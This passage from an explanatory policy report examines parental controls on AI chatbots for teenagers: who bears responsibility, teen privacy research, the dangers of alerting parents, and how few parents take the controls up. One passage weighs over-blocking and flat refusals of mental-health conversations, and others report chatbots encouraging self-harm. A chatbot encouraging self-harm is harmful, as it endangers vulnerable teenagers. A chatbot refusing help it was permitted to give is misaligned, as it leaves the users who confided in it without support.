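Another argument for putting companies first is that individual remedies can crowd out better ones. In a 2022 paper, the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein distinguished "i-frame" remedies, which help individuals behave differently within a system, from "s-frame" remedies, which change the system's rules or incentives. They argued that industries promote i-frame remedies to avoid s-frame ones. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which drew attention to consumers' choices by popularising the personal "carbon footprint".

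Some experimental evidence suggests that individual remedies can weaken support for structural ones. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge towards green energy. The effect shrank when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve.

Critics of AI companies make a similar accusation. The Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls* (2025) welcomes the controls but complains that children's online safety has long been "outsourced to families". OpenAI announced the controls on the day of the Senate hearing, and Fairplay called this a cynical attempt to undermine the hearing and stall regulation. Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) says OpenAI's later proposals came from the "same old playbook" as those of other technology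 companies.

The timing is suggestive, but a sincerely worried company would also have had reason to hurry. Companies' lobbying is better evidence. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the CHATBOT Act, which is built around family accounts, while the bereaved parents wanted the stricter GUARD Act. In a letter to senators, the parents objected to "proposals that seek to place most of the burdens on kids and parents".

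They did not name the CHATBOT Act, and their description would only partly fit it. According to the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill to Protect Kids on AI Chatbot Platforms*, companies would also have to limit manipulative features, and teenagers without a family account would get the most protective settings, with no way to loosen them. Those are s-frame rules, and OpenAI supported the bill. OpenAI's default protections and Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat for minors also change the product itself. On this evidence, the claim that companies offer parental controls to avoid regulation is mostly a guess about motive.

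Parental controls can hinder regulation even if nobody intends them to. Courts have treated them as a less restrictive alternative to limits on online content, so each new control may make such a limit harder to defend. The i-frame argument is stronger here because it does not depend on anyone's motives.

### Car seats, medicine caps and toys

Almost everyone at the hearing compared chatbots with a physical product. Jane Doe mentioned seat belts, and Garcia added tobacco and unsafe toys. Senator Richard Blumenthal said companies were behaving like a carmaker that sells a car with defective brakes and blames the driver for hitting a tree. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a car with good brakes still needs a careful driver. The rules for most children's products in the United States likewise assign responsibilities to both the manufacturer and the parent.

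- **Car seats.** Manufacturers must meet a federal crash standard, and state laws require adults to use the seats. A government survey in 2011 found that parents had made a significant mistake with almost half of them. By then, regulators had already required carmakers to build in anchors that make installation easier.
- **Medicine caps.** Since the 1970s, many medicines have had to come in packaging that most children under five cannot open quickly, but most adults can. An adult still has to close the cap and put the bottle away. Adults who don't want the special cap on a prescription can ask for an ordinary one.
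- **Toys.** Toys for children under three may not contain parts small enough to choke on. Many toys for children aged three to five may contain them but must carry a warning, which leaves parents to decide.
- **Pool fences.** Many local laws require the owner of a home pool to put up a barrier, and the owner is often the parent. Manufacturers have a separate duty to make drain covers that will not trap a swimmer.

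These comparisons support dividing responsibility between companies and parents. A toymaker may not sell a choking hazard for two-year-olds on the ground that parents can watch them, and by the same reasoning a chatbot company should not offer parental controls instead of a safe product. But the comparisons don't relieve parents of responsibility. The medicine cap is probably the closest model for chatbots, since the protection is on by default, an adult can opt out, and the designers tested it on both children and adults.

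Tobacco is different because American shops may not sell cigarettes to anyone under 21, even with a parent's consent. People who compare chatbots to tobacco are in effect arguing for keeping children away from chatbots. The comparison fits only if a chatbot offers children too little benefit to justify making even a safe version, which is easier to believe of a simulated girlfriend than of a homework tutor.

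A chatbot is also harder to test than a car seat. It can answer the same question in different ways, and its developer can change it the day after an inspection. A product standard for chatbots would therefore need repeated tests, whereas a car seat can pass once and go on sale.

### Rigid rules, blocked answers and false confidence

Opponents of new mandates reply that no developer or legislator can know each household. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* makes the same argument against requiring every chatbot to offer the same family account. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects that the bill would lock every kind of chatbot into one design. These are good objections to a law that prescribes the details of a parental control, but they are weaker against a law that sets how reliably a chatbot must respond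 to a suicidal child and lets the developer decide how to meet that standard. The Reason Foundation itself contrasts design mandates with standards based on outcomes, and CHILD USA wants companies to measure outcomes.

Companies facing strict duties may also block too much, as Ambrose fears. Raine wants ChatGPT to have no conversations about self-harm with minors. Companies claim that refusing to discuss mental health could hurt teenagers, which Torney calls "false and cynical" in his testimony. He is right that a chatbot should not act as an unqualified therapist, but he offers no evidence that refusals are harmless. A teenager who finally confides in a chatbot and gets a flat refusal may not try again. Crisis referrals avoid this problem, but a chatbot can make too many. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) recommends fewer for less urgent conditions such as ADHD.

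The cheapest way for a company to meet a strict duty may be to shut young people out altogether. To avoid this, CHILD USA proposes prohibiting specific conduct, such as sexual roleplay with minors, and explicitly protecting access to health information and support for victims. It praised a California bill, AB 1064, for doing this. Supporters considered the bill narrow, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it was broad enough to lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products.

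Built-in safeguards can also make parents less careful. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that safety caps on aspirin had a "lulling effect", in which parents trusted the cap and took less care with the bottle. A later study by Gregory Rodgers found that child-resistant packaging had cut young children's deaths from prescription drugs by about 45%, so any lulling did not cancel out the benefit. But that packaging worked fairly reliably, and a safeguard that often fails could do more harm than good by lulling parents.

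In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that a user was 13 without turning on its teen protections, so a parent reading the conversation could easily assume they were on. The group wants OpenAI to show families whether the protections are active, which seems an easy improvement. Tom Siegel, who heads the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, also tells parents to keep talking to their teenagers about AI. "We just can't outsource taking care of our kids to a tech product," he said, according to Fried (2026) in *Not safe for kids*.

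### Keeping minors out until a chatbot is shown to be safe

Some campaigners think companies should not offer these products to minors at all yet. Fairplay said in 2025 that ChatGPT should not be targeted at minors "until it is proven safe for them". Garcia said much the same at the Senate hearing about chatbots in their current form, according to IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*. In October 2026, after its own tests found serious gaps, Common Sense Media called on OpenAI to turn off teenagers' access until independent tests had verified the safeguards. OpenAI disputes those findings, Fried reports.

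The GUARD Act would put a ban for minors into law, and the ban would stay in place even if a product passed a test. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026 after hearing from bereaved families, according to Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide*.

Children now use chatbots while researchers find out what the chatbots do to them. If developers had to prove a chatbot safe before release, children would go without any benefits until then. Torney points out that drug companies already work this way. But regulators approve medicines with known side effects when the benefits are greater, and few medicines would meet a standard of complete safety. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw the model Adam had used, but no developer could honestly give that guarantee for a product that can answer almost anything.

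A workable rule would need a pass mark. For severe risks such as suicide, Common Sense Media expects a chatbot to refer the user to help in at least 95% of cases where its experts think a referral is warranted. Testers posing as teenagers can check this without exposing any children to risk, but they cannot find out whether a year of daily use makes a 14-year-old lonelier. Researchers would need to study young users to learn that, and a complete ban would leave few to study.

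A ban also depends on age assurance. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat users as minors unless it has verified that they are adults, which would extend the privacy problems described above to millions of adults. Some teenagers would lie about their age and get the adult version, and others would move to chatbots with weaker protections.

In his 2025 testimony, Torney proposed a narrower restriction that would bar under-18s from companion products and from conversations about mental health or emotional support, but let them use chatbots for other purposes. This would preserve most of the educational benefits. However, a teenager can move from schoolwork to personal problems within one conversation. Adam Raine began with homework, and a company applying this rule would have to notice when a student like him started asking for a different kind of help.

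## Young people's privacy and what monitoring does to trust

A company's software can notice that a student has moved from homework to a personal crisis only by analysing what the student types, and a person may then have to read the messages. This worries people who put young people's privacy first. They think teenagers have their own claim to privacy and growing independence, which neither a parent nor a company may override without a good reason. Few of them oppose all monitoring, but they want anyone who looks at a teenager's conversations to have a specific purpose, to look at no more than it requires and, in nearly all cases, to tell the teenager.

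### A right that belongs to the child

The main legal basis for this view is the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 16 of the treaty protects children against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy and correspondence, which leaves room for a parent with a good reason to look. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' right and duty to guide their children in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". Parents therefore have less say as a child becomes better able to make decisions, though the treaty sets no age for this change.

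In 2021, the committee that oversees the treaty applied it to digital technology in its General Comment No. 25. The committee said parents' monitoring should be proportionate and take account of the child's evolving capacities. It warned that careless monitoring could stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive. It also opposed routine, indiscriminate or secret surveillance of children, and said online counselling services should not need a parent's consent before helping a child.

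By that standard, a parent could reasonably read along while an 8-year-old uses a chatbot, but would need a specific reason to read everything a 16-year-old writes. *The monitored generation*, an essay by Foos and Manning from the youth organisation VoiceBox and Parent Zone, accepts that a severe illness or substance abuse can justify tracking a child's location. It also repeats a story about a 19-year-old student whose parents had kept a tracking app on his phone since high school. Once, when he slept at a friend's place, his mother sent campus police to check on him because he wasn't in his dormitory.

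The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child has limited force in this dispute. The United States has signed but never ratified it, and its general comments aren't binding even on countries that have ratified it. The Convention also requires governments to protect children from violence and abuse, so privacy can't always come first. Most people who hold this position agree that privacy should give way when a child's life is in danger. They differ from the other camps over how much evidence of danger is needed and whom the company should tell.

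A serious objection to hiding a 13-year-old's conversations from their parents is that only the company can then see them. The California State Assembly's paper cites a Stanford study which found that AI companies train their models on users' chats by default and that some developers keep the chats indefinitely. A privacy rule that applied only to parents would exclude the people most likely to care about the teenager. Such a rule makes sense only if it also limits what companies keep, who on their staff can read it and what they use it for. Those limits can conflict with safety, because a company that deletes every chat immediately can't notice that a child has been getting worse for a month.

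### A chat log and a browsing history

A chat log can reveal more about a teenager than her browsing history. The history might show that she opened a page about depression at midnight, while the log might show that she was thinking about a friend who had told her a secret, that she felt guilty about it, and that she had started to wonder whether she was ill too. The log exposes her friend as well as her own reasons and half-formed thoughts. Chatbots also ask follow-up questions, so she may reveal more to one than she would have written unprompted.

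People compare chat logs to diaries, but a chatbot answers, and its answers can be dangerous. A parent who reads a log is checking on the chatbot as well as the child, much as a parent might want to see letters their child receives from an adult the parent has never met. This gives parents a better reason to read a log than they usually have to read a diary. Testers can do part of this check without the child's log by posing as teenagers and examining the chatbot's answers.

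Parents may care more about what the child wrote than about how the chatbot answered. Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents about simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Twenty worried that the child might have harmful intentions, and many reacted more strongly to the child's question than to anything in the answer.

Some of the questions were ambiguous. "What's the easiest way to open a door without a key?" could come from a burglar or from a child locked out of the house. Another child asked for a realistic story about hurting someone, which might be a warning sign or just reflect a taste for horror. A parent who reads the log gets more information, but can also form a false impression that only a conversation with the child would correct.

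### Secrecy and what parents know

Parents learn much of what they know about their teenagers from what the teenagers choose to tell them, as the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr argued in 2000. If monitoring makes teenagers less willing to talk, their parents could end up knowing less than before.

In *I still haven't found what I'm looking for*, Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2013) followed 497 Dutch adolescents, aged about 13 at the start, and both of their parents for three years. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, both mothers and fathers reported knowing less about them a year later. The adolescents' increased secrecy helped to explain this link for mothers, but not for fathers.

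The study measured whether adolescents felt their privacy was invaded, and they might feel that way about a parent who only asks questions. It also compared different families with each other, which can mislead. In an invented example, Anna keeps few secrets and her parents rarely pry, while Ben keeps many and his parents pry a lot. Comparing the two suggests that prying and secrecy go together. But each teenager might find their parents less nosy than usual whenever they keep more secrets than usual. Within each family, more secrecy would then go with less prying, a kind of reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

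Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues (2018), in *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, found the same reversal in real data. They questioned 244 pupils aged about 14 at a Dutch secondary school up to three times, three months apart. Pupils rated their agreement with statements such as that their parents were "always nosing into my business", and said how often they kept secrets about school, free time and nights out. An older type of analysis, which mixes differences between pupils with changes in each pupil, gave the familiar result that feeling invaded predicted slightly more secrecy later.

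The researchers then separated differences between pupils from changes within each pupil. Pupils who generally felt more invaded were also generally more secretive (a strong correlation of 0.65). But when a pupil became more secretive than usual, that pupil felt less invaded three months later. The standardised effects were −0.39 and −0.27 for the two intervals, where 0 would mean no effect. Feeling more invaded than usual did not significantly predict later secrecy.

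Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that secrecy may help teenagers gain independence. A teenager who says less may give parents less to ask about. That might be healthy if the secret is a first kiss, but parents would also feel no need to ask if their child were hiding a chatbot that encouraged self-harm.

Research in China using the same type of analysis reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Peng, Hawk and Wang (2023), in *Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents*, questioned 289 young people every six months for a year. When these young people felt that their parents had invaded their privacy more than usual, they later kept more secrets and told their parents less. Their secrecy did not predict how invaded they felt afterwards.

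Culture and the time between surveys could both explain the difference, and neither sample was large. The Dutch studies consistently found that teenagers who feel more invaded tend to be more secretive. It is still unclear whether a parent who starts to pry will make a particular child more secretive, which is what a parent choosing a monitoring app needs to know.

A diary study suggests that it matters whether teenagers choose to tell their parents things. *Associations between youth disclosure, concealment, and autonomy in daily life* (2026) reports on 179 adolescents surveyed on 21 consecutive days. When they told their mothers more than usual, they felt more independent the next day, even in families where mothers were more intrusive. A transcript sent automatically gives a parent the same facts without the teenager choosing to share them.

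### Teenagers who accept monitoring

Most adolescents in *Tracking Teens*, a study of 525 pairs of Dutch parents and adolescents, thought it was legitimate for their parents to track them digitally, although they were less accepting of location tracking. The study covered tracking of location, schoolwork and money, and almost all the parents (99.6%) tracked at least one of these. How much parents tracked was unrelated to how well the adolescents were doing, but parents who tracked more scored higher on traits linked to control and fear.

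This is good evidence against the idea that any digital monitoring harms teenagers. But the researchers questioned each family only once, so they could not see whether anyone's well-being changed after tracking began. They also didn't ask about private conversations. A parent who checks a maths mark online learns something the school would have told them anyway, but the school would hardly tell them about a private chat about a breakup. *Adolescents' perceptions of privacy violations by parents, siblings, and friends*, a separate study of 158 adolescents, found that privacy experiences differed more between types of behaviour than between the people involved. Teenagers who accept one kind of tracking may therefore not accept another.

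Some teenagers want more monitoring. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards* reports a survey of 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17, who compared their own parents with what a "good parent" would do. Depending on the area of life, between 5.5% and 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more, and between 8.5% and 23.8% thought they should monitor them less. The adolescents who wanted more monitoring told their parents less and took more risks than those who were content with the current level. They may see a parent's respect for their privacy as a lack of interest.

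### What monitoring apps show, and how children rate them

Most monitoring apps were not designed with these differences in mind. For *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (2017), Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues installed 75 Android apps for keeping teenagers safe online and recorded 382 instances of 42 features. Of these, 89% served parental control, mainly monitoring and restriction, and 11% helped teenagers manage their own behaviour, for example by letting them call for help. Fewer than 1% supported discussion between parent and child.

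Apps that monitored an activity usually gave parents the details, such as the content of text messages. For any given activity, at most 3% of apps offered only a summary. The research is from 2016, so the exact figures are out of date, but Meta's list of topics would have been an unusual design then.

Children mostly rated parental control apps harshly. In *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018) searched more than 29,000 Google Play reviews and found 736 by children and teenagers, covering 37 apps. Of these, 76% gave the app one star. They averaged 1.8 stars out of five, compared with 3.7 for the remaining reviews, which parents presumably wrote. Of the young people's one- and two-star reviews, 35% complained that the app restricted too much and 23% that it invaded their privacy. One reviewer, whose father had installed an app because he didn't trust them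 with a phone, asked "then why should I trust him?"

Children with strong feelings about an app are more likely to review it, so we can't infer from the 76% what share of all monitored children dislike monitoring. The complaints still show what children object to. Among the minority who liked the apps, some said an app had helped them put the phone down or negotiate more freedom with their parents, and a 19-year-old had installed one for himself. According to Wisniewski and colleagues, one company dismissed teenagers' bad reviews as "proof that TeenSafe works".

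*Protection or Punishment* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared the designs of 58 apps with 3,264 reviews by parents and children. It examined how much detail each app gave parents, how much it told the child, and whether it helped parents and children talk to each other. According to Digital Child's summary of the findings, *Protection or punishment*, nearly half the apps had all-or-nothing restrictions, which both parents and children disliked. Both preferred a middle ground, such as blocking by category or a general summary of activity.

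The worst monitoring apps can be hard to tell from stalkerware, which is software that people secretly install on someone else's device to spy on them. In *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), published in the *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, Eva-Maria Maier, Leonie Tanczer and Lukas Klausner compared 20 parental control apps from Google's app store with 20 that parents have to get elsewhere. Of the 20 apps from outside the store, eight contained technical signs of possible stalkerware, half had no privacy policy, and three sent sensitive data without encryption. These apps also tended to hide themselves on the child's device.

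Such an app gives a child's messages to one more company and sometimes exposes them to interception. Even mainstream apps can share data more widely than parents expect. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 46 parental control apps, in which 72% shared data with third parties that their privacy policies did not mention. ChatGPT's controls don't give the messages to another company, since OpenAI already has the conversations.

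### When telling a parent is dangerous

A 15-year-old might ask a chatbot whether it counts as abuse if her father hits her only when he is drunk. If he can read her transcripts, he will find out that she has told someone. ChatGPT would not show him the conversation, but if she later writes that she wants to die, it alerts the linked parent, who may be him. She can unlink the accounts first, but ChatGPT will then notify him.

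This case is plausible, since parents make up about three-quarters of the people whom US child protection agencies hold responsible for abuse or neglect, according to government statistics. American teachers and doctors who suspect abuse must report it to the authorities, partly because telling the parent could make things worse. A chatbot company could likewise send such an alert to a child protection agency or a crisis service. But it would have trouble judging which accusations are true, and a mistaken report can lead to an investigation of an innocent family. The girl could die, though, if the company does nothing because the parent might be dangerous.

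A gay teenager who hasn't come out to his parents could be thrown out of the house if monitoring reveals his sexuality, even when there is no emergency. A transcript can expose him without containing anything alarming, and a weekly list with a heading such as "sexuality" could be enough. Even an alert that mentions only self-harm could lead his parents to ask what is wrong when he is in no state to decide what to tell them.

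In 2021, Apple planned to notify parents if a child under 13 viewed or sent a nude image in its Messages app despite a warning. Civil-liberties groups objected that the notices could endanger children with hostile parents, particularly LGBTQ children. Apple dropped the notices before releasing the feature, which instead blurred the image, warned the child and offered a way to message a trusted adult.

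Most teenagers are in neither situation, and their parents could reasonably ask why they should get less information because other parents are dangerous. But a company can't reliably tell these families apart, and it has to choose one default for all of them. A good parent loses fairly little by not seeing a transcript of an ordinary conversation, while a teenager with a violent parent could be seriously harmed if that parent sees one, which favours privacy as the default. In an emergency, a good parent's help may be vital, so the argument for privacy is much weaker and it matters more who is told.

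### Whether alerts stop teenagers from confiding

An alert can work only if the teenager first tells the chatbot something. A teenager who expects the chatbot to alert a parent might say nothing, use another chatbot or pretend to be asking for a friend. One parent told Driscoll and colleagues that children may feel comfortable asking a chatbot certain questions because they expect that it "will not reveal" them. No study of chatbot users has measured whether alerts change what teenagers confide, a question Driscoll and colleagues left to future research.

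The best indirect evidence comes from medicine. In a 1997 experiment, Carol Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 students at Californian high schools. In different versions, the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions for serious danger, or didn't mention it. When the doctor promised some confidentiality, 46.5% of students were willing to disclose information about sex, drugs or their mental health, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. Students were also more willing to go back to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality (72%) than to the one who explained the exceptions (62%).

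If teenagers treat chatbots the same way, emergency alerts would deter some of them, but far from all. However, the students were imagining a visit to a doctor. With a chatbot, some teenagers may forget about the alerts, and those who remember can open a different app in seconds.

Whether alerts do more good than harm depends on how much they help and how many teenagers stop confiding because of them. Suppose that 100 suicidal teenagers would confide in a chatbot without alerts, and that 10 of them would get help because it referred them to a crisis line. If 30% of those who confide get help with alerts, alerts do more good overall as long as fewer than about 67 of the 100 stop confiding. If alerts raise the share who get help only from 10% to 12%, the limit drops to about 17. In general, if *a* is the share of confiding teenagers who get help without alerts and *b* is the share with them,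 alerts are worthwhile as long as the share who stop confiding is below 1 − *a*/*b*.

These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that teenagers who fall silent get no help elsewhere. It also treats all teenagers alike, but the ones who fall silent would probably be those with the most to fear at home. Alerts could therefore help more teenagers overall while leaving that group worse off.

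### Less intrusive designs

Many parents don't insist on reading everything. When Driscoll and colleagues asked 24 parents how they wanted to learn about conversations like the 12 they had seen, 20 wanted alerts about flagged activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and 8 wanted summaries (they could choose more than one). Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. What parents wanted to see depended more on their child's age and personality than on the subject of the conversation, which suggests that a setting for each child would be more useful than one for each topic.

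Some of the parents said safety should override privacy. Others expected to monitor less as their children grew up, so that a teenager could ask for help with something sensitive without a parent reading it. The researchers did not interview any children, and parents who have just read a dozen worrying exchanges may want more oversight than they usually would.

The table applies several designs to the two hard cases above.

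| Design | What the parent learns | If the parent is abusive | If the teenager is not out at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Everything | Reveals that the child has reported abuse | Reveals it directly |
| Topic summary | Subjects, without the words | A heading about family problems may raise suspicion | A heading about sexuality may reveal it |
| Alert only in an emergency | The type of danger | May go to the abuser | May lead to questions the teenager can't safely answer |
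| Alert to an adult the teenager chose | Nothing, unless that adult tells them | Safer if the adult is independent of the parent | Safer if the adult already knows or would be supportive |
| Log that the teenager can also see | Whatever the log contains | The child knows what the parent has seen | The teenager can tell whether it has revealed anything |

Topic summaries are the compromise that reviewers of older apps liked, and Ghosh and colleagues recommended a similar approach for phones. It would tell a mother, for example, whom her daughter was messaging and how often, but not what they wrote. Summaries are harder to get right for chatbots because one conversation can cover both a history essay and a panic attack. A broad heading may hide the panic attack, while a specific one reveals almost as much as the transcript.

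With emergency alerts, parents learn nothing about most conversations, but the company's software still has to check all of them. The alerts therefore protect a teenager's privacy from parents much better than from the company. They also leave out things many parents would want to know about, such as a child asking for a mean joke to use on a classmate.

Letting the teenager choose a trusted adult deals best with both hard cases. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring the idea for teenagers, with parental oversight. The choice needs a check, since a 14-year-old might name a 20-year-old boyfriend, but a parent who can veto the choice can also block an aunt who knows about abuse. A school counsellor or a crisis service might be a safer alternative. An aunt or counsellor may lack the legal authority to agree to treatment, so a parent will often have to find out eventually, but someone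 who knows the family can help decide when and how to tell them.

A log that the teenager can see prevents secret monitoring without reducing what the parent learns. Secret monitoring may be fairly common. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital cites a survey in which 14% of adolescents said a parent did not track their location, while the parent reported tracking it. Foos and Manning want monitoring tools to be identifiable at all times to the person being monitored. They also want consent to expire after a fixed period, so that parent and child have to discuss the arrangement again.

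Driscoll and colleagues propose combining several of these ideas. Conversations would be private by default. If the system detected something worrying, it would alert the parent and suggest a short talk with the child. A parent who still needed to see more would have to give a purpose and a time limit, and the child would know about the access. Access would return to the minimum once the problem had passed. Nobody has tested this with families yet. It would suit parents who are willing to negotiate, but a parent who wants to read everything could keep giving new reasons to extend access, and the company would have to decide whether to refuse.

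## Whether parents set up and keep using the controls

Most of these designs do nothing for a teenager whose parents never link the accounts. Knowing how many parents link them would be very useful in this dispute, but the figure for ChatGPT isn't public. Torney and Radesky listed it among the things they still wanted to know when OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026. There appear to be no published figures for Meta AI or Character.AI either.

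The closest evidence comes from social media and from surveys about devices. The California State Assembly collected press reports about Discord, Snapchat and Instagram. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) reviewed documents from lawsuits against Meta and TikTok. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit whose members include Apple, Google and TikTok, surveyed families for *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) and again for FOSI (2026).

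| Control | Share using it | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental tools on Discord and Snapchat | Fewer than 1% of minors | Reported in March 2024 | California State Assembly |
| Supervision on Instagram | Fewer than 10% of teen accounts | End of 2022 | California State Assembly |
| Supervision on Instagram | 0.38% of young US users | March 2025 | Chapman and Steinberg |
| Supervision on Facebook | 0.15% of minors | — | Chapman and Steinberg |
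| Parental controls on a smartphone | 47% of US parents | 2025 | FOSI |
| Parental controls on a game console | 35% of US parents | 2025 | FOSI |
| Parental controls on a smartphone | 49% of US and Australian families with access to one | Spring 2026 | FOSI |

The two Instagram figures don't show that supervision collapsed, because "fewer than 10%" is only an upper limit and the true share in 2022 may have been far lower. The 2025 figure comes from Meta's own statements, quoted by an expert for the plaintiffs. The companies say they haven't yet had a full chance to present their evidence, but it is hard to see what context would make 0.38% a large share. The two smartphone figures don't show growth, because the later one includes Australian families.

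The share of parents who report a control on the phone is more than a hundred times the share of young Instagram users under supervision. Part of the gap arises because Meta counted accounts, while FOSI asked parents, some of whom may exaggerate or remember a control that lapsed when the child got a new phone. A phone control also covers many apps at once, and a parent can usually set it up before handing over the phone, without the child's agreement. In Britain, Internet Matters, a nonprofit that advises families, found that about four in five parents use at least one technical tool, but fewer than two on average. Parents with one or two tools probably have a screen-time limit or a broadband filter rather than a linked account for every app.

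ChatGPT's controls resemble Instagram's supervision much more than a phone's screen-time limit, so their linking rate could plausibly be in the low single digits. News coverage of teenagers' deaths may have pushed it higher. The Instagram comparison applies more directly to Meta AI, because parents can see the list of topics only if they have turned on supervision. At the March 2025 rate, about four in every 1,000 young American Instagram users would have a parent who could open that list. Meta has added several features for supervised accounts since then, and the rate may have risen.

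All these figures count controls that someone has switched on, so a parent who linked the accounts last year and has ignored every email since counts the same as one who checks the settings each month.

### What gets in the way

To set up controls, parents first have to know that their child uses chatbots. The Pew Research Center found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. If the two groups match, at least a fifth of the teenagers who used chatbots had a parent who didn't know. When FOSI asked about the past week, 38% of children said they had used generative AI, but only 27% of parents said their child had.

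Teenagers also use about 40 apps on average, according to a study that the California State Assembly cites. Most of them need no supervision, but a parent has to work out which ones do. Each company's tools cover only its own product. In an example from the Assembly's paper, a risky contact begins in a game's chat, continues on Discord and gets worse in Instagram messages. A parent would need three separate systems to follow it, and each would show only part of it.

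Linking a ChatGPT account requires an invitation and an acceptance, but OpenAI checks the parent's identity first. A representative said that linking can take several hours, though it is often much faster, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). A careless check could link a child to a stranger, but the delay means that a parent may not be able to finish setup in one sitting. Controls on a computer can take longer. The psychologist Jean Twenge called setting them up on a Mac "a day-long exercise in frustration".

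*More Tools, Less Control* (Shotbolt, 2026) reports that Parent Zone, which Shotbolt founded, counted 121 safety tools on eight platforms in 2023 and 747 on eight platforms in 2026. Only some of these were parental controls. The figure of 79 minutes per platform in Parent Zone's earlier research, which included WhatsApp and Google's search engine, also covers more than parental controls.

If the 79 minutes and the 121 tools come from the same research, as seems likely, each tool took about five minutes. Setting up one platform's tools in 2026 would take about eight hours at that pace, but Shotbolt writes that the tools are now quicker to activate, mainly because many more are on by default, and that companies have bundled some of them together. Her team also found no consistent definitions of user controls and parental controls, so any count depends partly on judgement. The count of 747 is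 therefore better evidence of how much parents have to sort through than of how long it takes.

After setting up the controls, parents also have to keep up with changes to them. Shotbolt found it impossible to tell when a company had last updated a given tool, so a parent who chose every setting carefully would have trouble finding out months later which ones had changed.

Even a parent who gets through all this needs the teenager to accept the link and not end it later. People who put privacy first may think some 16-year-olds are right to refuse. Refusals make low uptake hard to interpret, because an unlinked account looks the same whether the parent never asked or the teenager said no. According to Chapman and Steinberg, an expert for the plaintiffs suing Meta said teenagers could also get around the controls on one Instagram profile by creating a second and switching to it.

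### Which families go without

In 2023, Pengfei Zhao, Natalie Bazarova and Natercia Valle described "digital parenting divides" that follow parents' economic, social and cultural capital, which roughly means their money, connections and education. Parents with more of these are better able to use the most effective digital parenting strategies, according to the California State Assembly's summary of the research.

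*Parental Media Literacy* (2025), a study commissioned by Britain's technology department (DSIT), held 15 focus groups and ten interviews with British parents, focusing mainly on those with weaker digital skills. These parents also used controls, but they mentioned a narrower range. One relied on the filter that came with the home internet connection and had "no idea how to turn that on or off". Even a parent in the more skilled group was bothered that their children "teach me what to do online". A child who helps to set up a control may also learn how to get around it.

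Some of the parents started using controls only after something went wrong online, which is too late to prevent the first harm. The study can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers chose parents to cover a range of experiences. Language probably matters too, because a parent who reads little English may depend on a child to explain a help page. There is little evidence on how often this stops parents from using controls.

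Some of the children at greatest risk have parents with less time to set up and maintain controls. According to Internet Matters (2026), 79% of British children with additional needs, such as special educational needs or a health condition, reported at least one kind of online harm, compared with 63% of other children. Their parents have more reason to set up controls, but many are also busier with appointments and forms and lose more sleep.

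Account linking suits children in care even less. More than 300,000 American children are in foster care, and there seems to be no research on how many of them have a linked chatbot account. OpenAI lets guardians as well as parents send the invitation, but a foster carer may not know whether they have the authority to do so. If a child moves to a new home, the old link remains until somebody ends it, so an alert would go to a person who no longer looks after the child. Other teenagers have a linked parent in name only, for example because the parent works abroad or is too ill to deal with email.

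### Tools that start switched on

A default setting avoids most of these problems because nobody has to find it. Before Meta launched an optional reminder to take a break from Instagram, it projected that 99% of teenagers would not use it. According to the documents that Chapman and Steinberg examined, 0.4% turned it on.

According to TikTok's figures, 77% to 91% of users had daily screen-time reminders between January 2024 and January 2025. The company had made these reminders a default in 2023. Only about 1.5% used screen-time breaks, which were optional. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to adjust TikTok's time settings.

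These tools were for the apps' users, not their parents. TikTok's two features also differ in more than their defaults, and users may prefer a daily reminder to a break. Research on retirement saving provides a cleaner comparison because the choice stayed the same. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that 86% of new employees at an American company joined its savings plan when the company enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up themselves.

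Teenagers have more reason to switch off a time limit than employees have to leave a pension plan, so a default protects them best when only a parent can loosen it. Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the built-in restrictions on Instagram's teen accounts, which they need a parent's permission to relax. Some of them must have asked and been refused. But the restrictions also stay on if a busy parent never replies to a request, whereas supervision stays off until a parent sets it up. Restrictions that stay on may still change very little about what teenagers do.

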